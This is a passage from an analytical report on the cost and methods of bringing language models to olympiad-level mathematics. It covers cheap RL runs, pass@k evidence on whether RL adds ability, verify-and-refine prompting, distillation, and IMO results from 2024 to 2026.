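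*Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) describes a way to train on problems that the model never solves, which ordinary RL wastes. The researchers found 147 problems that their model failed in all 64 attempts, and had a stronger model write step-by-step solutions as guidance. They discarded the 11 problems that the stronger model also got wrong, then trained on the 128 with the shortest solutions. The results matched or exceeded those of ordinary RL training with 2,000 problems of mixed difficulty. However, finding the hard problems took 64 attempts at every problem in the original collection, and the method needs a stronger model that can already solve them, which a team working at the frontier may not have.

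These experiments suggest that a team can usually improve a small model's answers with few training problems, but they don't show that so few would be enough for olympiad proofs. SU-01's developers used about 25,000 problems for RL, and AlphaProof's started with a million.

### A training run for $4.71

In November 2026, Chung and Du reported in *PocketRL* that they had trained a 7-billion-parameter model for $4.71. They started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used 8,552 problems from MATH, which is also the source of MATH-500, after removing the test problems. The run took 7.3 hours on one RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card that rents for about 65 cents an hour. In each of 500 steps, the model made eight attempts at each of 16 problems, for a total of 64,000 attempts.

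The saving comes mainly from using less memory. Standard training needs about 113 gigabytes for a model of this size, because it keeps several copies of the parameters along with running averages of past adjustments. PocketRL uses one copy both to generate attempts and to train, and stores a small correction for each parameter so that rounding doesn't erase tiny changes. It also compresses the adjustments by keeping only the directions in which each layer's inputs vary most. Together, these methods reduce the memory needed to 18 gigabytes.

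Chung and Du compared the result with six released models that other teams had trained from the same starting point. The scores are averages over the six tests that Wang and colleagues used.

| Model | Estimated training cost | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| PocketRL-7B | $4.71 | 43.0% |
| RePO-Zero | $54 | 38.3% |
| Oat-Zero | $112 | 45.0% |
| GPG-Zero | $613 | 40.3% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | $788 | 41.1% |
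| ExGRPO | $944 | 45.2% |
| PRIME-Zero | $1,077 | 42.5% |

The six earlier models average 42.1%, slightly below PocketRL-7B, although two of them beat it by about 2 points. Across the table, cost and score are only weakly related. Chung and Du estimated most of the older costs by applying rental prices from November 2026 to the hours and chips each team used, so falling chip prices explain little of the difference in cost.

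The $4.71 covers one successful run and excludes evaluation, storage, idle time and the search for the method. An AI agent working on a research platform found the main techniques and wrote the first version of the code, and Chung and Du then repeated and extended the experiments. The figure also excludes what Alibaba had already paid to pretrain the starting model and specialise it in mathematics.

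Two earlier projects each trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters. DeepScaleR's developers reported a cost of about $4,500, and VibeThinker's reported about $7,800. The two models' scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table, because PocketRL's tests cut off every answer at 3,000 tokens, while DeepScaleR and VibeThinker can reason at much greater length.

Chung and Du also tested Qwen3.8-27B, a newer and larger model. Before they trained it, it averaged 47.9%, higher than all seven models in the table. After 100 steps of RL, which cost about $24, it averaged 64.7%. A developer who had waited for the newer model could have beaten the older specialists without any added training, though a larger model costs more to run.

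### What the scores leave out

All of these results are far below olympiad level. PocketRL-7B solved 79.9% of MATH-500 but only 12.5% of the 2025 AIME, or about two questions on a 15-question paper. The tests also check only the final answer. SU-01's starting model was far better at finding answers than at writing proofs, so even a large improvement in answers may be weak evidence of better proofs.

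Some of the gain comes from learning to present an answer properly. Wang and colleagues found that this accounted for much of the improvement when they trained on just one problem, for many of the problems they tried, and for a similarly large part when they trained on the full set. They also trained a model with no reward for correct answers, only an incentive to vary its output. Its MATH-500 score rose by 27.4 points, compared with 37.6 points for training on one problem. Other researchers found in 2025 that some Qwen models improved on MATH-500 even with randomly assigned rewards, while models from other families gained little or nothing. A large gain on this test is therefore weak evidence that the rewards taught the model any mathematics.

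The starting score can also depend on the test procedure. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores 50.0% on MATH-500 if it always outputs the most probable next token, but 30.2% if it samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities. PocketRL's gain is therefore 50 points when measured from the lower score and 30 from the higher one.

Old test problems may also have been in the pretraining data of the Qwen2.5 models. RL could then raise the score by making the model more likely to reproduce an answer from that data. Removing the test problems from the RL data, as Chung and Du did, doesn't fix this. The 2025 AIME is a safer test because it took place after the release of Qwen2.5-Math in September 2024. PocketRL-7B improved on it from 2.5% to 12.5%, a real gain but a much smaller one in points than on MATH-500. The AIME is also harder, so leaked problems may not explain the whole difference.

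### Does RL add ability?

If training on one problem can double a model's score, the model may have had the ability all along. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is right. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

RL can raise a model's accuracy on single attempts while lowering the share of problems it solves at least once in many attempts. For example, a base model might solve Problem A in 10% of its attempts and Problem B in 2%. After RL, it might solve A in 60% of attempts but never solve B.

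| | Problem A | Problem B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL, 1 attempt | 10% | 2% | 6% |
| After RL, 1 attempt | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| Before RL, 128 attempts | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| After RL, 128 attempts | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Training has made the model five times as accurate on a single attempt, but it can now solve only one of the two problems.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They used six mathematics tests to compare Qwen2.5 models of 7 billion to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B with versions trained by RL. The trained versions solved more problems when given one attempt at each. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every test. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128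 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL makes a model more reliable on problems it can already solve, but stops it from solving some that it could have solved before. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, could add new ways of reasoning.

A model can sometimes reach the right answer by guessing. An AIME answer is one of 1,000 whole numbers, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. To check for guessing, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the AIME problems that the models rarely solved. The base model had reached the right answer on seven of these, and in five of the six clear cases at least one solution was sound. The RL version had a sound solution in four out of six. This makes pure guessing an unlikely explanation, but the sample is tiny. Leaked test problems could also have helped the Qwen base models.

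### Longer training and harder tasks

Another reply is that the RL runs were too short. Khatri and colleagues describe an NVIDIA project, ProRL, that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks. Its developers reported solution strategies beyond those of the base model. Khatri and colleagues trained for more than three times as many steps, but they measured average accuracy rather than pass@k, so their study doesn't settle whether longer runs let a model solve problems its base model can't.

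The effect of RL also depends on the task. Cheng, Huang and colleagues used up to 1,024 attempts per problem and found, as Yue and colleagues had, that RL usually lowered pass@k in mathematics. When pass@k did improve, the base model had generally started out weak. On BoxNet, a puzzle that the base model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34.0% to 51.0%.

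They also compared the methods the models used on 240 questions. RL reduced the average number of different methods per question from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. The base model may already use some of these methods, but rarely. A method it uses 5% of the time would be missing from all 16 answers 44% of the time.

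Their mathematical analysis supports the same conclusion. It assumes that a model chooses a strategy from a fixed list and then carries it out. RL changes only how often the model chooses each strategy, but pass@k can still rise or fall. A higher pass@k therefore doesn't prove that RL has created a new strategy, and a lower one doesn't prove that it can't.

In chess, Shen and colleagues could look at individual moves. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it brought out correct moves that had been almost absent, but it also reinforced some wrong moves. The almost absent moves are hard to classify in this dispute, because a move that a model would make once in a million attempts is technically within its ability but too rare to rely on.

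### A few decisions in each solution

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for the choices that RL changes. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with RL, first removing any duplicates of the 2022 and 2023 AIME problems from the training set. On the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, RL raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%.

They then ran the two models together. When the models disagreed about the most probable next token, the trained model supplied it; otherwise the base model did. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but the combination scored 18.4%, achieving about 90% of the gain from training. Most of the mathematics was therefore already within the base model's reach. However, the average solution was about 6,200 tokens long, so the trained model still chose roughly 250 tokens per solution.

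Some of the changes were simple. The trained model usually began with "Alright", and making the base model start with this word raised its accuracy to 13.2%, about a third of the gain. The later choices were harder to imitate. Fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not reproduce their benefit, and a method that makes the base model favour its more probable solutions gave no consistent improvement on the AIME.

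The combination also kept more of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. It can't replace RL, because it needs the trained model at every step. The result suggests that the loss of variety is a side effect of current training methods and that higher accuracy doesn't require it.

### Catching up without RL

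If RL mainly makes a model more reliable, a general model can catch up by making more attempts. With a 2% chance of success per attempt, it needs 114 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one correct solution. A model that RL has raised to 20% needs 11. At one cent per attempt, RL saves about $1.03 per problem, so a $5,000 training run recovers its cost after about 4,850 problems. For the six problems of an IMO, the extra attempts would cost far less than the training run.

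This only works if something can pick out the correct solution. In Lean, the proof checker does so. Proofs in ordinary language need a judge, and when few of the proofs are correct, even a low rate of false acceptances can leave most of the accepted proofs wrong. Suppose a model writes 100 proofs, of which 2 are correct, and the Nemotron contest panel judges them with the same error rates as in its audit, accepting 1.1% of incorrect proofs and 18.7% of correct ones. Only about a quarter of the accepted proofs would be correct. If 20 of the 100 were correct, about 80% of the accepted proofs would be. Making a model more reliable at prose proofs therefore reduces the number of attempts needed and also makes the accepted proofs more likely to be correct.

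If RL adds ability, a general model may not be able to catch up just by making more attempts. If its chance of solving a problem were one in ten million per attempt, it would need about 23 million attempts for a 90% chance of success, which would cost $230,000 per problem at one cent per attempt. It would then have to catch up through a better base model, imitation of a stronger model, or RL of its own.

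For small models and short answers, the evidence mostly favours the reliability view. The comparison of Nemotron's three versions also fits this view, since the general version recovered most of the specialists' early lead through a longer search. But the general version had already been through RL, as most current general models have. Its result is therefore evidence about catching up without further specialist training, and we can infer little from it about how a model with no RL would do.

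## Experiments on reaching the same level by prompting or imitation

A team that can't afford a large RL run can still raise a model's olympiad score by building a better procedure around an existing general model or by training the model to imitate a stronger one.

### A loop of drafting, checking and repair

In July 2025, the month OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced their gold medals, two researchers reported similar results from a model that anyone could use. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, trained nothing. They wrote one prompt for solving problems and another for checking solutions, and used the same model for both jobs:

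1. The model drafts a solution. The prompt demands rigor and tells the model to submit partial results if it can't find a complete proof.
2. The model reviews its draft and tries to improve it.
3. The checking prompt asks the model to go through the solution line by line and list the faults without fixing them. It labels each one a critical error, which breaks the argument, or a justification gap, where the conclusion may be right but the reasoning is incomplete.
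4. In an optional step, the model reviews the list and removes faults that aren't real.
5. The model repairs the solution, which then goes back to step 3. If the model disagrees with a fault on the list, it can reword the proof to prevent the misunderstanding.
6. The pipeline accepts a solution that passes five checks and rejects one that keeps having serious faults.

Huang and Yang repeat the whole procedure, in parallel or in sequence, until a run succeeds.

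Part of the gain comes from extra reasoning tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens in one call, and it almost always used them all on the draft. Step 2 gives it up to 32,768 more, as does every repair. By comparison, SU-01's typical first draft on the 2026 US olympiad took 106,000 tokens.

The five checks are better at catching faults that the checker misses occasionally than faults it misses consistently. If each check independently had a 50% chance of missing a fault, the fault would survive all five about 3% of the time. But Moshkov and colleagues found a worthless proof that passed all 24 checks by their three models, so repeated checks by similar models are far from independent. Requiring five passes in a row also slows the search, since a correct proof that passes each check 80% of the time will pass all five only 33% of the time. Huang and Yang considered their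 checker quite reliable after long use, but they did not measure its error rates.

### Results on IMO 2025

By October 2025, the pipeline had solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems with each of three models. Huang and Yang compared this with scores from MathArena, a project that tests models on new contests. In *MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), each model wrote 32 solutions to a problem and picked the best in a knockout tournament. Human experts then graded the chosen solution.

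| Model | Problems solved with the pipeline | Share of points with the best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 6 | 31.6% |
| Grok 4 | 5 of 6 | 21.4% |
| GPT-5 | 5 of 6 | 38.1% |

The baseline for Grok 4 is uncertain, because Balunović and colleagues themselves list only 5 points out of 42 (11.9%). Choosing the best of 32 solutions already raises a model's score considerably. A MathArena grader who read some of the unselected solutions estimated that scores would have been below 10% without the selection.

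All three models failed on Problem 6, which asks for the smallest number of tiles that can cover a grid under certain conditions. Gemini found an easy arrangement with 4,048 tiles and tried to prove that no fewer would work, but it relied on the false assumption that every tile lies entirely on one side of the uncovered squares.

Huang and Yang judged the IMO proofs themselves, whereas independent experts graded the baseline. In *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, one commenter, apparently Huang or Yang, said they had checked the solutions carefully, and another complained that they had not published the details of their steps. Huang and Yang have since released the code and the proofs in full.

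The first two versions of Huang and Yang's paper also relied on hints. Huang and Yang told Gemini to try induction on Problem 1 and analytic geometry on Problem 2. Without hints, it had solved only Problems 3, 4 and 5, for 21 points, enough for bronze that year. In the third version, Gemini solved Problems 1 and 2 without hints but used more computation. They concluded that the hints had only shortened the search. This is plausible for such general advice, but the gold-level result without hints came later than the original announcement.

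### What the loop may have cost

Huang and Yang don't give the number of calls or the price, but the MathArena results allow a rough estimate. Running Gemini on the six problems cost about $108. If each problem took 32 attempts and 31 matches between those attempts, that is 378 calls at about 29 cents each.

The pipeline needs at least seven calls to accept a solution: a draft, an improvement and five checks. At 29 cents per call, that would cost about $2. A hard problem could cost far more. Li and colleagues, who used the same kind of loop for SU-01, allowed ten runs per problem, each with up to 30 rounds of checking and repair. With two calls per round, plus a draft and an improvement in each run, that would be 620 calls, or about $177.

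The tournament cost $18 per problem, so the pipeline may have used less computation than the baseline on easy problems and much more on hard ones. Huang and Yang attribute the whole improvement to their method, but some of it could come from spending more. At $177 each, six problems would cost about $1,060, far less than any olympiad training run with a known cost.

### Later trials of prompting

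The best evidence for the pipeline comes from MathArena, which ran Huang and Yang's public code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students. The competition took place after the code's release. Gemini scored 57.7% on its own and 94.5% with the pipeline, which would have ranked 92nd and 3rd among the 434 human contestants. The test covered undergraduate mathematics, so the prompts evidently work beyond the IMO.

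Researchers have since used similar methods in physics and research-level mathematics. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) reports full marks on the theory part of a physics olympiad, though the problems had been public for months. Scientific American describes a mathematics system that lets a ChatGPT model consult a "council" of other companies' models when it gets stuck. The system had the best score in a 2026 comparison, six or seven out of ten, but at a significant cost.

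By 2026, the strongest general models could solve many olympiad problems without a loop. GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on that year's US olympiad, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026). In *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026), Cline, which makes a coding agent, describes giving eight models the IMO 2026 problems with one instruction, to submit their strongest complete solution. GPT-5.6 Sol scored a perfect 42 for $3.23. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30, one point above the gold threshold, for 12 cents.

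V4 Flash's 12-cent gold is doubtful. Cline took the best of several attempts at each problem, but the price covers only the single best run. Models did the grading, and nine of the 30 points were partial credit on Problems 2, 3 and 6. Model judges overrated the Nemotron system's proofs of Problems 3 and 6, which officially earned one point each. With those official scores on the two problems, V4 Flash would have had 27 points and missed gold. Cline's judges may have been more accurate than Nemotron's, because only Cline's had reference solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol's result is much safer, since it had 13 points to spare and other groups have reproduced it.

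### Imitating DeepSeek-R1

Unlike prompting, distillation changes a model's parameters. *DeepSeek-R1* directly compares distillation with RL. DeepSeek-AI trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B, an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters, with more than 10,000 steps of RL. It fine-tuned another copy on the roughly 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1.

| Added training | AIME 2024, one attempt | AIME 2024, vote over 64 attempts |
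|---|---|---|
| RL | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| Distillation from R1 | 72.6% | 83.3% |

Even when the RL copy submitted its most common answer from 64 attempts at each question, it did worse than the distilled copy did with one attempt. Smaller distilled models also beat the 32-billion-parameter model trained by RL. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* gives scores of 55.5% and 69.7% for Qwen2.5 models of 7 billion and 14 billion parameters that learned from the same number of R1's examples.

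The fine-tuning was probably cheap. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the model went through them twice, the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token gives

6 × 32 billion × 8 billion ≈ 1.5 × 10²¹ operations

At 400 trillion useful operations a second, this would take about 1,100 GPU-hours, or $2,700 at the H100 rate of $2.49 an hour. DeepSeek-AI put the added training for the teacher, R1, at $294,000, over a hundred times as much, and its base model at a further $5.6 million. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* cites other estimates for the base model, from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million.

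Imitation worked better than RL for this small model, but RL may still be necessary, since R1's own ability came largely from RL. The 32-billion-parameter base model may have been too weak to find good strategies by trial and error.

### A thousand examples or fewer

Two papers from early 2025 tested how few examples a student model needs. Both started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the instruction-following version of the same Alibaba model.

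For *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues collected about 59,000 problems with solutions generated by a Gemini reasoning model. They kept 1,000, chosen for quality, difficulty and variety. Training on these took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about 7 GPU-hours, which costs around $17. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 26.7% to 50.0%.

A technique called budget forcing raised the model's AIME score to 56.7%. When the model is about to finish early, the program replaces its end marker with the word "Wait", which makes it continue and often recheck its work. The AIME set has only 30 questions, so the gain was two correct answers.

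The choice of examples mattered more than their number. Training on a random 1,000 gave a score of 36.7%, while training on all 59,000 gave 53.3% and took 394 GPU-hours. The cheap run on the best thousand still depended on the larger collection, which someone had to generate and filter first.

In *LIMO: Less is More for Reasoning*, Ye, Huang and colleagues reached 57.1% with 817 examples, and a revised version reports 63.3% with 800. They selected hard problems and solutions with clear, well-organized reasoning, some of which R1 wrote. The model was the same size as s1's and was trained on about as many examples, so the fine-tuning probably took tens of GPU-hours at most.

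Ye and colleagues argue that a well-pretrained model already knows the mathematics and needs only a few good demonstrations of how to use it. The success of RL training on a single problem supports this view. But both distilled models scored well below the 72.6% that a model of the same size reached with R1's 800,000 examples, so more examples still seem to help.

### A teacher that scores the student's attempts

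Learning from a fixed set of solutions has a weakness. The student practises continuing the teacher's reasoning, but in a test it has to continue its own, and an early slip can lead to a position that the teacher's solutions never cover. On-policy distillation avoids this by having the student write the attempts. The teacher then scores every token:

token score = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

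Suppose the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.05. The score is log(0.05 ÷ 0.5), or −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. If the student gave it 0.6 and the teacher would have given it 0.9, the score is +0.4. RL gives one score for a whole attempt, while this method gives 10,000 scores for an attempt of 10,000 tokens. The teacher doesn't have to write anything, and it can score an unfinished attempt.

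Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, took up the method after Alibaba's Qwen team published this comparison for its 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model:

| Training | AIME 2024 | Added GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions | 55.0% | Not published |
| The same, then RL | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation achieved a higher score with a tenth of the chip time. Thinking Machines Lab then ran its own version, in which fine-tuning Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 solutions brought the model to 60% and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised it to 70%. Reaching 70% with more fine-tuning alone would have taken an estimated 2 million solutions, if the trend had continued.

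By the company's count, the on-policy stage used about 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations, including the teacher's scoring. The extra fine-tuning would have used 1.5 × 10²¹, about nine times as many. Having the teacher write the extra solutions would have taken another 3.4 × 10²¹, bringing the total to about thirty times that of the on-policy stage. The larger ratio applies to a team that has no ready-made set of solutions to download.

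The teacher in this run was Qwen3-8B, a finished model of the same size as the student, because it worked slightly better than the 32-billion-parameter one. The company still used the larger model's size when counting operations. Alibaba had therefore already trained an 8-billion-parameter model to have this ability, and the experiment copied it into another copy of the base model. This is good evidence that copying an ability takes little compute, but not that a small model can learn everything a much larger one can do.

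### Cheaper distillation in 2026

*Lightning OPD* (Wu, Han and Cai, 2026) reduced the cost again. Normally the teacher has to run throughout training, because the student's attempts keep changing. Wu and colleagues had the student write its attempts once, before this stage, and stored the teacher's probabilities for every token, so the student could train without the teacher running.

| Student | After fine-tuning | Standard on-policy distillation | *Lightning OPD* |
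|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 56.7% | 65.4%, 72 GPU-hours | 68.1%, 20 GPU-hours |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 63.7% | 68.5%, 120 GPU-hours | 69.9%, 30 GPU-hours |

These are AIME 2024 scores. If the chips were H100s, 30 GPU-hours would cost about $75. The hours don't include the fine-tuning, which produced most of the improvement. The shortcut also requires the same teacher for both stages. Wu and colleagues found that using one model to write the solutions and another to score the attempts made the student worse, even with standard on-policy distillation.

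The number of problems seems to matter little in this method. *Beyond Prompt Count* (2026) reports experiments with a student that scored 13.3% on the 2024 AIME and a teacher that scored 75.2%. Training on a single problem raised the student to 27.3% or 33.5%, depending on the collection the problem came from. With 3,840 problems, the scores were 36.0% and 33.5%. The best of these runs closed only 37% of the gap between student and teacher.

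### Models that teach themselves

Imitation would not require a stronger model if a model could act as its own teacher. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to favour the answers it is already likely to give. The method raises the probability of each complete answer to a power, then rescales the results so that they total 100%. With a power of 4, two answers with probabilities of 60% and 40% would change to about 84% and 16%.

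The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems without giving it any answers. Its accuracy on 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 rose from 4.2% to 10.8%, the same as with RL that used the correct answers. In 240 attempts each, both trained models got 26 right and the untrained model got 10. A second model improved from 7.1% to 14.2%. For weak models like these, much of RL's effect may be to increase how often they give good answers they could already produce.

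The approach has worked less well with stronger models. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) tested a method in which the teacher is the same model with access to extra information, such as a solution to the problem. The training harmed all five reasoning models they tried when the problems required long chains of thought, even though a model with access to the solution should be better at judging each step. Olympiad proofs need long reasoning, so self-teaching is not yet a substitute for a stronger teacher.

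### One AIME score by three routes

The Qwen results let us compare the cost of three ways to reach about 68% on the 2024 AIME. All three routes below start with the 8-billion-parameter model, which scores 55.0% after fine-tuning on a teacher model's solutions. The third adds no training and instead takes a vote over 64 attempts at each question.

Alibaba has not published a voting score for this Qwen model, so the comparison uses an estimate. In DeepSeek-AI's test, voting over 64 attempts added 13.0 points to a model that scored 47.0% and 10.7 points to one that scored 72.6%. Assuming a gain of 12 or 13 points, the Qwen model would reach 67% or 68%. The table also uses assumed prices of $2.49 per GPU-hour and one cent per attempt.

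| Cost layer | RL | On-policy distillation | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 score | 67.6% | 74.4% | about 67–68% (assumed) |
| Base model | Free download | Free download | Free download |
| Fine-tuning to 55.0% | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Added training | $44,600 | $4,500 | None |
| Stronger model needed for this stage | No | Yes | No |
| Cost per question | $0.01 | $0.01 | $0.64 |

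For the 30 questions of one year's AIME, voting is by far the cheapest method, at about $19. But it costs 63 cents more per question than using a trained model, so on-policy distillation becomes cheaper than voting after about 7,100 questions, and RL after about 71,000. On-policy distillation is cheaper than RL at any volume if a suitable teacher is available.

Even the RL route began with a teacher model's solutions, so none of the three routes shows what it costs to reach this level without a stronger model. Voting works only when many attempts can agree on one short answer, so it doesn't help choose between proofs.

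The scores may be too high. Balunović and colleagues compared models with human contestants on the 2024 and 2025 AIME and found that most models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 exam than expected, probably because its problems were in their training data. For QwQ-Preview-32B, an Alibaba reasoning model, the gap was nearly 60 points. A teacher model that has memorized answers may pass them on to its student models, so some of the gains from distillation on this test could come from copied answers. The effect on the comparison is hard to judge, because RL and voting can also bring out memorized answers.

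### What prompting and imitation can show

A prompt can't add mathematical training to a model, so if Gemini 2.5 Pro solved five IMO problems inside a loop, it could already produce the necessary steps, at least occasionally. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* makes a similar argument about Google's gold medal. Its writer had suggested in March 2025 that public models such as o3-mini had much of what they needed to solve that year's US olympiad problems, even though they scored badly, and saw Deep Think's later success as fulfilling that potential.

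This supports a short catch-up time for general models. But the companies behind Gemini, Grok and GPT had already used RL to train them to reason. The pipeline, like the test of Nemotron's general version, therefore shows only that prompts and extra computation can replace the last stage of specialist training.

The loop also works only as well as its checker. Shao and colleagues trained DeepSeekMath-V2 specifically to identify the real faults in its own proofs, and they found that it usually could when it failed to solve a problem. General models have become better checkers too, but their developers may well have paid for similar training.

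Imitation has a different limit, because someone has to build the teacher. The $17 run for s1 and the $75 run for *Lightning OPD* cover only the student's training. R1's 32-billion-parameter student cost an estimated $2,700 to train. Adding the $294,000 for R1 itself makes the total over a hundred times as large, before counting the base model. A government that wants to know what it costs to create a new ability should use the larger figure.

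A company deciding whether to follow a competitor has good reason to use the smaller cost figure, because DeepSeek-AI has already spent the $294,000 and a follower can download R1 without spending it again. SU-01's developers used DeepSeek's models in this way for both solutions and judgments. The total cost to all developers includes the teacher's training only once, and each new student adds only the cost of its own training.

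The follower has to wait until the teacher exists and then get access to it. Standard on-policy distillation requires the probability the teacher assigns to each of the student's tokens. These probabilities are easy to get from a downloadable model, but a company can refuse to reveal them for a closed one. Fine-tuning on written solutions, as s1 did with Gemini's, requires only the text. A developer that keeps its model private, as OpenAI did with its 2025 gold-medal model, can prevent both. Competitors then have to use another teacher or do the expensive training themselves.

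## Contest results from 2024 to 2026 and the time general models took

A company can prevent others from copying its model by keeping it private, but competitors may still reach the same level through their own training. Olympiad results show how long that took. In July 2024, two specialist systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 points on the IMO problems. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google each scored 35 with language models. A year later, several models that anyone could pay to use scored a perfect 42.

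### The two gold scores of 2025

Alexander Wei of OpenAI announced the company's result in a statement that Willison, a software developer, reproduced on a blog. An experimental model solved five of the six problems under the students' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Scientific American reports that three former IMO medalists graded the proofs, which OpenAI also posted online.

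Google's model solved five problems too, and IMO coordinators officially graded its work. SpaceDaily's *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025) quotes the confirmation that it scored 35 points. In Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*, the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, says the graders found the solutions clear and mostly easy to follow. OpenAI did not formally take part.

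A few weeks earlier, Myers (2025) had suggested two rules for such tests in the Lean community's online chat. The coordinators who grade the students' work should also grade the AI's, and a system that makes many attempts should choose which to submit, so that people don't pick the best one. OpenAI's result didn't meet the first rule, but that probably matters little here, because graders are more likely to disagree about partial credit than about complete proofs.

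### How general the 2025 models were

Wei attributed the result to general-purpose RL and extra test-time compute, and denied using a "narrow, task-specific methodology". OpenAI also said it had not trained the model specifically on IMO tasks, according to The Decoder. That rules out a training run devoted to the IMO, but leaves open how many olympiad problems were in the ordinary training data. The model was not available to the public, so outsiders could not test it on other tasks.

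Google disclosed more specialization, in a statement quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. It trained this version of Gemini with new RL methods on data that included theorem proving, and gave it a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems. It also added general hints about IMO problems to the model's instructions. Google's system started from a general model and worked in ordinary language, but it does not count as a general model if that means one with no further training for mathematics.

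The best public model scored far below both companies' models. In MathArena's best-of-32 test on the same problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 13 points out of 42, which is 22 below the two companies' scores and 6 below the bronze line. Some of the gap came from how the model was used, since Huang and Yang later got five complete solutions from it by using a loop of checking and repair.

Epoch AI described the public models' results as "not half bad" because Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one fairly hard problem in a best-of-four comparison. Despite its score of 13, the model may therefore have had a good deal of ability that it could not yet use reliably.

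### Official entries in 2026

For IMO 2026, AI developers received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, and had to return solutions within a set time. The official graders gave NVIDIA's Nemotron system 30 points, one above the gold medal cutoff.

Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social media company also known as RedNote, announced that its model dots-note-3.0 had earned a perfect 42 at the IMO, a score only seven of the 666 students achieved that year. According to GMA Network's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*, the company said that the rules prohibited human intervention, that it had submitted the solutions to the IMO's organizers for grading, and that no language model had previously achieved a perfect score under official judging.

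Huawei announced full marks for its system, Celia, in the same week. GMA Network describes the grading only for Xiaohongshu, so Huawei's score is less certain.

Neither company's announcement makes clear whether its system is a specialist. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that dots-note-3.0 is the lightest of three related models and that RedNote promised to release it for anyone to download. A perfect official score from a light model would be strong evidence of falling costs, but the press reports don't give the model's size or how much computing it used.

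### Full marks from public models

The best-documented perfect score for a general model is in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, which reports the model's test results. Anthropic asked Opus 5 for a rigorous proof of each IMO 2026 problem and gave it no tools or search procedure. Each answer, including the reasoning, could use up to 256,000 tokens.

Opus 5 wrote four independent solutions to each problem. Anthropic had a model write a scoring guide for each problem and checked the guides against published solutions. Three models then judged every proof, and a proof counted only if all three accepted it. They accepted all 24. Two of the three judges were Anthropic's models, but human experts also graded one solution per problem, chosen in advance, and gave each 7 points.

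Because Anthropic reported every solution, this result is better evidence of reliability than a single perfect paper would be, but 24 successes still leave some uncertainty. If each attempt had an 88% chance of success, the model would solve all 24 about 5% of the time, yet a single attempt at each of the six problems would produce a perfect paper only 46% of the time. Anthropic also replaced attempts that ran out of tokens with new ones at a lower effort setting, and one of the 24 solutions came from such a replacement.

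Opus 5 needed little search. One attempt at all six problems was limited to 1.5 million tokens, while the Nemotron system generated 2.31 billion, about 1,500 times as many. The difference in cost is probably smaller, because the two models may need very different amounts of computation per token.

### The same models in different software

The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of five models on the same problems, which were released after every model's training cutoff. Each model worked first in its own company's coding agent, a program that lets a model use tools over many steps, and then in AutoFyn. AutoFyn runs a model in rounds, gives each round a short summary of earlier work, and counts a round as progress only if a separate check supports it.

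The graders gave 7 points only for a complete argument and 0 points if an essential step lacked proof. A model that was not part of the run audited each proof, and three past IMO medalists reviewed the audits.

| Model | Company's own agent | AutoFyn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.0 | 42.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.0 | 34.7 |
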